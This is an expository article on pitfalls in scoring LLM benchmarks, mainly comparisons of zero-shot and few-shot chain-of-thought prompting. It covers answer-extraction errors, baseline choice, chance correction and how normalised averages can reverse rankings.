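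In another example, a smaller model concluded that someone had bought 10 pieces of candy, then gave the answer as 60. A mismatch can also produce a correct answer after wrong reasoning. After the irrelevant phrase about a good restaurant nearby, text-davinci-002 wrote that some candy would last 2.2 days, but it correctly answered "2" when asked for a numeral. Kojima and colleagues counted the answer as correct while noting that the reasoning was wrong.

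The second prompt also lets the model state an answer when a zero-shot CoT solution reaches the length limit before its conclusion. Few-shot CoT has no such step, so if a solution is cut off, the program takes the last number so far, which may be an intermediate result. Few-shot solutions tend to be as short as the exemplars, so this probably made little difference in 2022.

Kojima and colleagues checked part of this by repeating the zero-shot tests with a plainer second prompt, which ended "the answer is" and did not specify a format. This changed the zero-shot CoT score from 40.7% to 40.5% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 79.3% on MultiArith. Few-shot CoT led by 8.0 and 14.3 points, so the wording of the second prompt can't explain its lead. The check does not cover the difference between searching forwards and searching backwards.

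### Correct answers that the program missed

A later scoring error was more serious because it affected the two methods unequally. Cheng and colleagues found it in two widely used open-source evaluation tools, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct. On GSM8K, these tools take the last number in the model's output as its answer. But the study prompted the models to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around a formula. If a model wrote another number after the box, the tools scored that number instead.

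In their example, the question is how fast a woman called Marissa must walk the rest of her route. The model put the correct answer, 6, in the box, but the tool recorded 12.

The lamp problem from the first section, whose answer is 3, can show how this happens. Suppose that a model with no exemplars writes:

> A third of 18 is 6, and half of 6 is 3. So `\boxed{3}` of the 18 lamps are red and need a new bulb.

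Suppose also that the same model, given exemplars in the 2022 style, writes:

> A third of 18 is 6, and half of 6 is 3. The answer is 3.

The reasoning is identical and both answers are right, but the scores depend on the rule.

| Extraction rule | Output without exemplars | Output with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 18, wrong | 18, wrong |
| Last number | 18, wrong | 3, correct |
| Number after "The answer is", otherwise the last number | 18, wrong | 3, correct |
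| Number in the box | 3, correct | Blank, wrong |
| Number in the box, otherwise the last number | 3, correct | 3, correct |

Exemplars appear to improve the model's mathematics under the last-number rule and to damage it under a strict box rule. Only the last rule in the table scores both outputs correctly.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the exemplars also had their answers in boxes, but always at the end of the solution. A model that copied this format ended with its answer, so the last-number rule worked. The error therefore lowered the zero-shot scores most, and correcting it was enough to move the zero-shot prompt from behind the few-shot prompts to ahead of them.

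They also tested which parts of the exemplars had produced the earlier advantage, still using the faulty rule. They replaced the questions with "xxx" in one version. In a second, they also replaced the solutions but kept the closing words "So the answer is" and the answer. In a third, they replaced everything. Accuracy fell with each version, and in the third it was back at the uncorrected zero-shot level.

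The second version is the most informative. It contained no mathematics to learn from but still scored higher than a prompt with no exemplars, so some of the apparent benefit of worked solutions came from a closing phrase. The questions and solutions might account for the rest by making the format more obvious or by helping the models reason. Rescoring the same outputs with the corrected rule would separate these explanations, since a difference that came only from format should disappear.

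Cheng and colleagues note that a strict rule might suit a test of whether a model keeps to an output format. Keeping to a format is worth measuring when, for instance, another program has to use the answer. But it should have its own score, since readers will take "GSM8K accuracy" to be about mathematics.

### Scoring by probability

On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can also score a model without having it write an answer. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. This avoids unreadable answers but requires the evaluator to make other choices.

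Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, compared four such rules on the same models, without exemplars and with a standardised prompt. The first compares only the probabilities of the option letters. The second uses the full text of each option and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. If option $a$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and $q$ is the question, its score is

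$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(t_j \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

Every term is zero or negative, so this rule tends to favour short options. The other two rules try to correct for that by dividing the sum by the number of tokens or characters. The table shows some results for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, two models from 2023.

| Rule | HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B | MedQA, Llama 2 70B | OpenBookQA, Llama 2 70B | OpenBookQA, Mistral 7B |
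|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option letters | 82.3% | 25.1% | 61.2% | 64.6% |
| Full text, sum | 64.8% | 50.8% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| Full text, per token | 82.8% | 47.1% | 63.6% | 56.2% |
| Full text, per character | 83.8% | 47.0% | 60.6% | 57.0% |

No rule is best on every test. Correcting for length raised scores a lot on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about physical situations, but lowered them on the medical questions in MedQA. In Pimentel and colleagues' figures for OpenBookQA, Mistral 7B scored higher than the 70B model when they compared only the option letters, although they write that the 70B model did best on every test under every rule.

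On MedQA, all four models that Pimentel and colleagues tested, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, got between 22.9% and 25.1% when scored by option letter, about what guessing would give. When scored by the full text of the options, the same models ranged from 28.4% to 50.8%. The largest model very likely knew more medicine than the smallest, so comparing letters probably failed to measure what the models knew.

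These results matter for chain of thought (CoT) because only a direct answer can be scored from option probabilities alone. With CoT, the model has to write its reasoning first. If an evaluator scores direct answers by probability and CoT answers by searching the text, the difference in scores reflects both the reasoning and the change in scoring rule, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

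### How to catch these errors

The obvious remedy is to request the same answer format in every condition, end the exemplars' solutions in that format, and score all the outputs with the same program. This would not have prevented the error with the boxes, because Cheng and colleagues requested a box in every prompt and the tool did not take that format into account.

Another remedy is to report how often the program found no answer, so that readers can bound the true accuracy. If a method scores $a$ with unreadable answers counted as wrong, and a share $u$ of its answers are unreadable, its true accuracy is between $a$ and $a + u$, provided that the program read the other answers correctly. Suppose zero-shot CoT scores 80% with 10% unreadable, and few-shot CoT scores 85% with 1% unreadable. Few-shot CoT could then be anywhere from 6 points better to 5 points worse, so the scores would not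 show which method was better.

The rate of unreadable answers would not have revealed the problem with the boxes either, because the program did find a number in those cases. To catch such errors, an evaluator can score the same outputs with a second extraction rule and read the ones where the two rules disagree. For a GSM8K test, the rules could be "number in the box" and "last number". The model doesn't have to run again, and reading a few dozen disagreements should be enough to show which rule is at fault.

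It also helps to read some outputs on which the rules agree, because both rules could make the same mistake. For example, both could accept a wrong answer that happens to contain the right number.

### One test, two baselines

Errors in extracting the baseline's answers can make a method look far better than it is. The clearest examples are the results for StrategyQA and Coin Flip, the task of tracking whether a coin is still heads up.

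Kojima and colleagues ran their zero-shot tests with two answer requests, one that specified the format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is", and a plain one, "The answer is". For zero-shot CoT, they used matching wordings with "Therefore" in front. The first score in each pair in the table comes from the wording that specifies the format, and the second from the plain wording. The last column compares the better of the two direct scores with the better of the two CoT scores.

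| Test | Direct answer | Zero-shot CoT | Gain, format specified | Gain, plain wording | Gain, best against best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7% / 54.3% | 54.8% / 52.3% | +42.1 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8% / 53.8% | 91.4% / 87.8% | +78.6 | +34.0 | +37.6 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3% / 33.6% | 67.5% / 61.8% | +18.2 | +28.2 | +18.2 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% / 29.7% | 52.4% / 52.9% | +21.1 | +23.2 | +21.6 |
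| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% / 72.6% | 64.6% / 64.0% | −4.2 | −8.6 | −8.0 |
| MultiArith | 17.7% / 22.7% | 78.7% / 79.3% | +61.0 | +56.6 | +56.6 |
| GSM8K | 10.4% / 12.5% | 40.7% / 40.5% | +30.3 | +28.0 | +28.2 |

On StrategyQA, thinking step by step more than quadrupled accuracy with the first wording but made no clear difference with the plain wording. Kojima and colleagues report that the phrase brought no gain on commonsense tasks, but their main table contains both results, and a later author could easily quote the misleading first one.

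The low scores almost certainly come from answers that were not in a readable format. Guessing on two-choice questions should be right about half the time, which would give about 1,145 correct answers on StrategyQA's 2,290 questions. A score of 12.7% is only about 291. If the answers had been readable, reversing every one would have given 87% accuracy, which is implausible when the same model got only 54.3% with the other wording.

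It is much more likely that most answers contained neither "yes" nor "no" in a form the program recognised. If the model was right on about 54% of the answers the program could read, a total score of 12.7% means the program could read only about 23% of all answers. The same calculation for Coin Flip gives 24%.

Kojima and colleagues did not publish the direct answers to these questions, so we can't tell what the model wrote instead. The program has at least one weakness that could contribute. It removes quotation marks, full stops, commas and colons, but not brackets, before looking for "yes" or "no", so it would miss "(No)". A model prompted with "(Yes or No)" might well answer in brackets.

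With the baseline corrected to the plain wording, the direct score on Coin Flip is close to guessing, and the phrase still adds 34 points. So a bad baseline makes the size of the gain wrong, but the method can still have an effect.

Specifying the format is sometimes the better choice. On Date Understanding, which has six lettered options, the plain wording lowered the direct score by 15.7 points, probably because the model wrote out a date instead of a letter, leaving no letter for the program to find.

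The gains vary mainly because the baseline varies. Over the 11 tests that Kojima and colleagues ran with both wordings, changing the wording moved the direct score by an average of 10.9 points and the zero-shot CoT score by only 2.1. Perhaps a model answering directly relies on the prompt to indicate what kind of answer to give, whereas after writing out its reasoning it only has to repeat its conclusion. Whatever the reason, evaluators should check the baseline prompt at least as carefully as the method they are testing.

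Comparing each method's best scores, as in the last column, gives both methods the same number of attempts, so neither benefits more from a lucky wording. On these tests, this comparison removes the apparent gain on StrategyQA and leaves the large gains on arithmetic almost unchanged.

The baseline matters less when comparing the two CoT methods with each other. If both gains are measured from the same baseline, subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves the difference between the two scores. But published gains often start from different baselines. Wei and colleagues measured theirs from exemplars with bare answers, which score higher on GSM8K than a zero-shot direct prompt. Comparing a gain measured this way with Kojima and colleagues' gain for zero-shot CoT would make the two methods look closer than they are.

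### Models that reason without a request

Many recent models write out their reasoning without being asked, so there are now two plausible baselines. The direct baseline includes an instruction to give only the answer, while the default baseline contains the question with no instruction about whether to show reasoning.

Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K seem to disagree about whether zero-shot CoT works because they chose different baselines. Sprague and colleagues found a gain of 66.9 points over a direct baseline, while Khan and colleagues found a gain of only 0.5 over their default baseline. The studies' CoT scores differ by only 5 points, so the baselines account for nearly all of the difference in gains.

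If $S$ is accuracy with the request to think step by step, $D$ is accuracy with the direct prompt and $B$ is accuracy with the bare question, then

$$S - D = (S - B) + (B - D).$$

The first part, $S - B$, is what the request adds to the model's usual behavior. The second, $B - D$, is what the model loses when the prompt stops it from reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the second part makes up almost all of the gain.

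The right baseline depends on the question. The direct baseline suits someone who wants to know how much a model's accuracy depends on written reasoning, or a company deciding whether it can save time by asking for short answers. Someone deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to a prompt needs the default baseline, because the alternative is to leave the phrase out, not to forbid reasoning. A claim that the phrase "improves reasoning" by 67 points compares it with the direct baseline, when the default baseline is the relevant one.

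Each baseline can also go wrong. A reasoning model given a direct prompt may still reason at length before its visible reply. The baseline score then includes the benefit of reasoning, so CoT appears to add nothing. Results with a default prompt depend on the template around the question, which is probably what went wrong in Ge and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models.

### Both baselines in one study

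A research group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has compared the two baselines directly. Its first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), showed that small changes in the prompt or the scoring could produce very different results from the same model. Its second report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (June 2025), applied this finding to step-by-step prompting.

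The study used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and three prompts. The direct prompt asked for the answer alone, the default prompt made no request about reasoning, and the third asked the model to think step by step. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, for 4,950 answers per model and prompt. Repeating the questions shows how consistent a model is as well as how often it is right.

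The step-by-step prompt generally improved the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning modestly over the direct prompt. It made little difference for the many such models that already wrote out some reasoning with the default prompt. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from it, although it made them take longer and write more.

The step-by-step prompt could also reduce the number of questions that a model answered correctly every time, even when it raised the average, because the two measures are sensitive to different questions. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, it gets all 25 right with probability $p^{25}$, which is only about 60% for $p = 0.98$. A small risk of error on easy questions therefore greatly lowers the count of perfect results but barely changes the average.

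An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that with the direct prompt, a model always answers 80 of the 198 questions correctly and gets each of the other 118 right 10% of the time. Its average is 46%, and it has 80 perfect results. With the step-by-step prompt, it gets each of the 80 easy questions right 98% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. Its average rises to 57%, but its expected number of perfect results falls to about 48.

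The average is enough for ranking models or estimating how many questions they can solve. The number of perfect results is more relevant if someone will ask a question once and act on the answer. However, it is more sensitive to extraction errors than the average, because one unreadable answer out of 25 is enough to make a result imperfect.

These results come from a single test, so they don't show that written reasoning has become unimportant in general. Sprague and colleagues found that CoT helps mainly with mathematics and logic. Answering directly lowers Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K far more than the modest differences on GPQA Diamond would suggest.

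## Putting gains on a common scale

Llama 3.1 8B gained 66.9 points on GSM8K from written reasoning. On a test where its baseline was 90%, it could have gained at most 10. Tests also differ in the score a model would get by guessing. Researchers therefore often rescale scores before comparing or averaging them, and the choice of scale can change which method ranks higher.

### Five measures

Let $a$ be accuracy with the method under test, $b$ accuracy with the baseline prompt, $c$ the accuracy of random guessing, and $r$ accuracy with a reference method, all as fractions between 0 and 1.

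| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $a-b$ | Extra correct answers, out of all questions |
| Ratio | $a/b$ | Accuracy as a multiple of the baseline |
| Share of the gap closed | $(a-b)/(1-b)$ | Net share of the baseline's errors that disappear |
| Chance-corrected score | $(a-c)/(1-c)$ | Position between guessing and perfection |
| Share of a reference gain recovered | $(a-b)/(r-b)$ | The method's gain as a share of another method's gain |

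The gain is the easiest to interpret, since 30 points means 30 more correct answers per 100 questions.

The ratio is unstable when the baseline is low. On the last-letter task in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, text-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 57.6%, a ratio of 288. A baseline of 0.2% is one correct answer in 500, so one more lucky answer there would have halved the ratio to 144 while reducing the gain by only 0.2 percentage points. The ratio also depends on whether one counts right answers or wrong ones. A rise from 90% to 96% multiplies accuracy by only 1.07 but removes 60% of the errors.

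Ratios make more sense when the question is how much ability a model has kept. *How to train your model organism* (2026) concerns models that researchers have deliberately altered to study some behavior. It divides each altered model's MMLU accuracy by the original model's and caps the result at 1. Even here, a model with no ability left would not score 0. If the original model scored 80%, an altered model that guessed every answer and got 25% right would score 25/80, or 0.31.

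The share of the gap closed equals the relative reduction in errors. A model that goes from 90% to 96% accuracy makes 4 errors per 100 questions instead of 10, so it has closed 60% of the gap.

The chance-corrected score comes from a simple picture of how a model takes a multiple-choice test. Suppose that it knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Then

$$a = k + (1-k)c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

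In tests by Hebenstreit et al., GPT-4 got 85% on both CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. The formula gives 0.81 for CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 0.70 for StrategyQA, which has two. Hebenstreit et al. got 0.82 and 0.69 using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that makes a similar correction. The correction matters more for weak models. On the medical questions in MedQA, Google's Flan-T5 scored 22% and GPT-4 scored 65%, which makes Flan-T5 look about a third as good. Their alphas were 0.02 and 0.55, so Flan-T5 did little better than guessing.

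The formula ignores partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of four options and then guesses between the other two will score about 50%. The formula then gives one third as the share of answers known, even though the model can't identify any of them with certainty.

Chance correction changes the size of gains as well as scores. If a method lets a model solve 20 more yes-or-no questions out of 100, accuracy goes up by only 10 points, because the model was already guessing half of those 20 correctly. Correcting both scores turns the 10 points back into 20. On a single test, however, correction leaves the share of the gap closed exactly as it was:

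$$\frac{(a-b)/(1-c)}{(1-b)/(1-c)} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

The chance level also cancels out of the share of a reference gain recovered. An evaluator can therefore calculate either measure without knowing the chance level, though it is still useful for checking whether the baseline makes sense.

### How much of the exemplars' gain the instruction recovers

The last measure in the table suits the comparison between zero-shot and few-shot CoT. With few-shot CoT as the reference, it gives the share of the benefit that one can get without writing any exemplars. For text-davinci-002, with the scores that Kojima and colleagues reported, the calculation is

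$$\text{GSM8K: } \frac{40.7-10.4}{48.7-10.4} = \frac{30.3}{38.3} = 79\%, \qquad \text{MultiArith: } \frac{78.7-17.7}{93.0-17.7} = \frac{61.0}{75.3} = 81\%.$$

Here are all five measures for the same scores. Guessing gets almost nothing on either test, so the chance-corrected score is just the accuracy.

| Measure | GSM8K, zero-shot CoT | GSM8K, few-shot CoT | MultiArith, zero-shot CoT | MultiArith, few-shot CoT |
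|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 30.3 points | 38.3 points | 61.0 points | 75.3 points |
| Ratio | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Share of the gap closed | 34% | 43% | 74% | 91% |
| Chance-corrected score | 41% | 49% | 79% | 93% |
| Share of few-shot gain recovered | 79% | 100% | 81% | 100% |

The instruction closed more than twice as much of the gap to a perfect score on MultiArith as on GSM8K, but it produced about four fifths of the exemplars' gain on both tests. The tests differ mostly in how much either method could help this model.

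The four-fifths figure changes little with the choice of baseline. With the plain answer wording in the zero-shot prompts, the shares are 77% and 81%. With Wei and colleagues' baseline, which uses exemplars that give only the answer, both shares are 76%.

The choice of reference matters more. The instruction recovers 98% of the gain that a prompt with only two worked exemplars gives on GSM8K, and 91% on MultiArith. The share also depends on the model. For PaLM 540B on GSM8K it is 69%, or 93% when both methods sample several chains and take the most frequent answer. So the claim that "zero-shot CoT gets you 80% of the way" fairly summarizes the results for one model with eight exemplars in 2022, but it is a poor general rule.

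### On one test, the scale cannot change the winner

Few-shot CoT wins in every row of the table, and this is no coincidence. When the test, the model and the baseline are fixed, $b$, $c$ and $r$ are constants, so every measure subtracts a constant from $a$ (zero, in the case of the ratio) and divides by another constant. If two methods score $a_1$ and $a_2$, the difference between them on the new scale is

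$$\frac{a_1-a_2}{D},$$

where $D$ is 1 for the gain, $b$ for the ratio, $1-b$ for the share of the gap, $1-c$ for the chance-corrected score and $r-b$ for the share of a reference gain. As long as $D$ is positive, the method with the higher accuracy stays ahead.

In practice, only the last of these denominators is likely to be negative, when the reference method does worse than the baseline. On CommonsenseQA, text-davinci-002 scored 68.8% with direct prompting and 64.6% with zero-shot CoT. If zero-shot CoT were the reference, a method that scored 60.4% would "recover" 200% of the reference gain, although it fell twice as far below the baseline.

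An evaluator who only wants to know which prompt works better for one model on one test can therefore skip the scaling and compare the two accuracies. Scaling matters when the evaluator combines results from several tests or models into one number.

### Choosing the zero and the one

Apart from the gain, all of these measures have the same form. They pick one score to call 0 and another to call 1, and place everything else on a straight line between them. BIG-bench, the collection of tasks from which BIG-Bench Hard was drawn, has a normalised metric that puts this in general terms. As Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give it, the formula is

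$$\frac{\text{raw} - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}},$$

where "raw" is the task's ordinary score and "low" and "high" are its lower and upper bounds. If "low" is the score for guessing and "high" is a perfect score, this is the chance-corrected score. If "low" is the baseline and "high" is the reference method, it is the share of a reference gain recovered.

*PoETa v2* (Almeida, Pires and colleagues, 2025) rescales scores on a suite of 44 Portuguese tasks, using random guessing and a perfect score as the endpoints. In the paper's example, a model that answers at random gets 25% on a task with four options and about 0% on a task with open-ended answers. Its average is 12.5%, which means nothing by itself. After rescaling, its average is 0.

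The correction can also apply to each format or question separately. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) corrects the scores for three question formats before averaging them. The chance level is a third for two of the formats and a half for the other. In *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, the number of options varies by question. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer to a question with $K$ options scores $-1/(K-1)$, so guessing averages out to zero.

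Guessing and a perfect score are not always sensible anchors, and Longjohn and colleagues note that a good value for "high" can be hard to determine. In their analysis, they used the highest and lowest scores from resampling the test data. Others use results from actual systems. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) sets zero at what a trivial policy would achieve, such as a random guess or a default recipe, and one at the best result known to be attainable. The builders fix both anchors when they create a task, which at least stops anyone from choosing them after seeing the results.

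Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, measured both anchors. In their benchmark, a model rebuilds a software package, and the raw score is the number of the package's own tests that pass. They ran the tests with no code to find the floor, and with the original code to find the ceiling. For a package called pandera, 1,577 tests passed with no code and 1,807 with the original. An ordinary coding agent passed about 5 tests more than the floor, and the new method passed 183 more. On a scale where the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, these results are 0.02 and 0.80. As shares of the ceiling, they are 88% and 97%, which makes the ordinary agent look nearly as good as the new method.

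Anchors based on other models have to change as models improve. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets 0 at the score of a model the developers wanted to match or beat, and 1 at the score of a stronger target model. The developers replaced the target as their own model got better, and they warn that aggregate scores are directly comparable only under the same references. For example, a raw score of 50% becomes 0.5 if the anchors are 40% and 60%, but 0.25 if the target is raised to 80%.

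### How averaging can reverse the result

Suppose that a model takes two tests of equal length. These scores are invented.

| | Baseline | Instruction | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, accuracy | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Task B, accuracy | 90% | 96% | 92% |
| Task A, gain | | 30 points | 40 points |
| Task B, gain | | 6 points | 2 points |
| Mean gain | | 18 points | **21 points** |
| Task A, share of the gap closed | | 33.3% | 44.4% |
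| Task B, share of the gap closed | | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Mean share of the gap closed | | **46.7%** | 32.2% |

The exemplars win on mean gain and the instruction wins on mean share of the gap closed. Neither average contains a mistake. They differ because they give the tasks different weights. Over $T$ tasks, the mean share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{a_t-b_t}{1-b_t} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(a_t-b_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{1-b_t}.$$

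The weight $w$ is 1/0.9 for Task A and 1/0.1 for Task B, so a point on Task B counts nine times as much as a point on Task A. The exemplars are 10 points ahead on A and 4 points behind on B, so they fall behind overall once a point on B counts more than 2.5 times as much as a point on A. The mean ratio uses the weight $1/b_t$, which in this example makes a point on A count nine times as much as a point on B, and the exemplars win by 3.0 to 2.5.

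The ranking can also depend on whether one averages the share of errors removed on each task or pools the errors first. Over 100 questions from each task, the baseline makes 90 + 10 = 100 errors, the instruction makes 64 and the exemplars make 58. So the exemplars remove 42% of all the errors and the instruction 36%, although the instruction has the higher mean share. "Share of errors removed" could mean either calculation, so a paper should state which one it used.

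Averaging shares of a reference gain can also make each of two methods appear better than the other. Suppose one method gains 10 points on one test and 20 on another, while a second method gains 20 and 10. The first method's gains are 50% and 200% of the second's, an average of 125%, and the second's gains are 200% and 50% of the first's, which also average 125%. Adding up each method's gains before dividing avoids this problem because both totals are 30 points, so each method recovers 100% of the other's gain.

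Which weighting is better depends on what the average is for. If users will ask equal numbers of both kinds of question, they can work out from the mean gain how many more correct answers to expect. One argument for the mean share is that going from 90% to 96% may be a bigger achievement than going from 10% to 16%, and someone who has to check and repair every error will notice it more. But the mean share gives the most weight to tests that the baseline has nearly solved. Those tests have few questions left that can separate the methods, and a larger proportion of those questions may be faulty. The mean gain is therefore the safer main figure for comparing two prompts.

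### A reversal in published scores

The invented example is extreme, but reversals also occur in real results. Sprague and colleagues grouped their tests by the kind of reasoning required. The table shows GPT-4o mini's average scores for three of the groups, and the last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Group | Direct answer | Zero-shot CoT | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
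| Knowledge | 73.6% | 83.1% | 9.5 points | 36.0% |
| Symbolic reasoning | 48.1% | 60.9% | 12.8 points | 24.7% |
| Mathematics | 22.9% | 59.7% | 36.8 points | 47.7% |

With GPT-4o mini, CoT added more points on symbolic reasoning than on knowledge questions, but it closed a larger share of the gap on knowledge. All 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested gained more points on symbolic reasoning, but six of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed a larger share of the gap on knowledge.

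So the claim that CoT helps more with symbolic reasoning than with knowledge holds for all of these models when gains are measured in points, but for only eight of them when gains are measured in shares. The claim about mathematics is safer, since mathematics has the largest gain on both scales for GPT-4o mini.

The same thing can happen with one test and two models. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen 2 7B rose from 84.7% to 89.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 94.6% to 97.2%. Qwen gained nearly twice as many points but closed 31% of its gap to 100%, compared with 48% for Gemini.

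### When the scale makes little difference

If one method beats another on every test, it also wins overall under any positive weights. The overall ranking can reverse only if each method wins on some tests and the denominators differ enough to change the result.

Plain differences and chance-corrected scores often give similar rankings. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, and calculates the excess over chance both ways. The two versions rank pairs of models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The chance-corrected score divides the plain difference by a denominator, and eight of the ten denominators are between 0.90 and 0.99, so the division changes little.

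Jin and colleagues scored the same runs under four conventions that treat the floor and the ceiling differently. The choice of convention affected the new method's average score far more than its lead over a version that edited retrieved code in a more ordinary way. The average ranged from 0.459 to 0.524, while the lead stayed between 0.102 and 0.106.

The choice of scale can change rankings considerably, as it does in *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents adjust the settings of machine-learning experiments. One of its measures puts the starting result at 0 and the published result at 1, and another takes the ratio of the agent's result to the published result. The agent Kimi-2.6 came seventh of 15 on the first measure and third on the second. Much of the difference comes from two graph-learning tasks on which Kimi-2.6 got the first measure's lowest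 possible score. Without those tasks, it would have come fourth on that measure.

### Small gaps and bad baselines

The share of the gap closed becomes very unstable as the baseline approaches 100%. With zero-shot CoT, GPT-4o rose from 98.1% to 98.9% on ARC Easy. This gain of 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500, closes 42% of the gap. In mathematics, the same model gained 26.8 points, from 36.5% to 63.3%, which also closes 42% of the gap. Because the published ARC scores are rounded, the true share for ARC Easy could be anywhere from 38% to 46%. Llama 3.1 70B lost 0.4 points on ARC Easy, or −19% of its gap.

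Jin and colleagues avoid very small denominators by accepting a score only if the floor and ceiling differ by at least five tests. Five is still few, because with that gap each test changes the final score by 0.2.

A baseline below chance causes a different problem, because part of the measured improvement only brings the model back up to guessing. On StrategyQA, unreadable answers gave text-davinci-002 a faulty baseline of 12.7%. Its zero-shot CoT score of 54.8% closes 48% of the gap from that baseline, but only 1% from the 54.3% baseline obtained with the plain wording. Chance correction makes this fault easy to spot, because it turns 12.7% into −75%.

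No rescaling can extract a meaningful gain from Sprague and colleagues' scores on GPQA. Guessing gets 25%, and 20 of the 28 scores (14 models, each with two prompts) are below that. Qwen 2 72B rose from 18.1% to 21.0%, a relative improvement of 16%, but both scores are worse than guessing. All 28 scores are between 18.1% and 28.3%, and Llama 2 7B did slightly better with CoT than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such similar scores from such different models seem to reflect a fault in the test set-up more than what the models know.

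The level of agreement expected by chance can be hard to work out when answers don't come from a fixed list of options. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examines whether an AI agent uses its tools in the same way when the request comes in another language. Some overlap occurs even between unrelated tasks, so the researchers estimated chance agreement by pairing records from different tasks. For Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.95 depending on the benchmark. Agents appeared to keep 71–73% of their consistency when the language changed, but they kept 15–18% when only agreement above chance was counted.

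### Perfect scores that nobody should get

Every formula with a 1 in its denominator assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, a model that solves everything correctly will score less. If 3% of the key is wrong, a method that raises accuracy from 90% to 96% seems to close 60% of the gap, but it has closed 6 of the 7 attainable points, or 86%. If 5% of the key is wrong, the attainable gap is 5 points and the method has closed 120% of it. In that case the model must sometimes be matching the key's mistakes, perhaps because it saw the test in training.

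Hebenstreit et al. found that a sizable part of some crowdsourced tests allowed more than one reasonable answer. More advanced models tended to point this out in their reasoning and decline to choose. The highest achievable score could therefore be lower for CoT than for direct answers, since a prompt that asks only for a letter leaves no room to point out the ambiguity. If so, some of the direct prompt's score comes from keeping the model from expressing doubt.

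Checking the questions by hand is the best way to estimate the ceiling, but it is slow. Evaluators can save time by checking only the questions that all the strong models get "wrong", though this will miss errors in the answer key that the models also make.

### Noise in the baseline

Both methods' gains are measured against the same baseline score, so any random error in that score shifts both gains by the same amount. On a 200-question test with a true baseline of 50%, the measured baseline has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If it comes out 4 points low, both gains will be 4 points too high. Two 5-point gains over the same baseline run are therefore not independent evidence of improvement.

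Subtracting one gain from the other cancels the shared baseline, but dividing them does not. Suppose few-shot CoT scores 60% and zero-shot CoT scores 54%. With a baseline of 50%, zero-shot CoT recovers 40% of the few-shot gain. If the baseline is 46%, the share is 57%. If a formatting fault lowers the baseline to 12.7%, the share is 87%. A baseline that is too low can make the weaker method look almost as good as the stronger one. Reflection AI acknowledges a related limit, which is that its confidence intervals treat the reference scores as exact.

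### Clipping

Many benchmarks clip rescaled scores to a fixed range. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets results worse than a random policy to zero and results better than the expert to the maximum. Jin and colleagues also keep scores between 0 and 1. Huai and colleagues clip scores to between −1 and 1, which they say limits the influence of tasks with a small gap between baseline and target. Reflection AI does not clip its scores.

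Clipping negative results to zero hides harm, which is a serious fault when comparing prompts because CoT does lower some scores. It also makes noise look like improvement. If a useless method happens by chance to get +4, −4, +2 and −2 on four tests, its mean is 0, but clipping raises it to 1.5. Clipping the scores of single questions would be worse. In MuseBench's scheme, it would change the negative mark for every wrong answer to zero, so the average would be ordinary accuracy with no correction for chance.

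Allowing scores as low as −1 avoids some of this, but does not distinguish between results at that limit. Three of Huai and colleagues' agents scored exactly −1.000 on the graph-learning tasks, so readers cannot tell from the scores which did the most damage.

### What to report beside a rescaled score

The most important figures to publish are the raw accuracies of the baseline and each method on each test, along with the number of questions. Readers can use these figures to calculate all five measures, but can't recover them from an average of shares. Accuracies need at least one decimal place, and counts of correct answers are better when the gap is small.

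Readers also need to know the anchors and their sources: the chance level, the exact baseline prompt, the reference method and its number of exemplars, and the version of any model whose score sets the zero or one on the scale. If the evaluator clipped scores or dropped tests with small denominators, the report should state how many results were affected and give the average without those steps.

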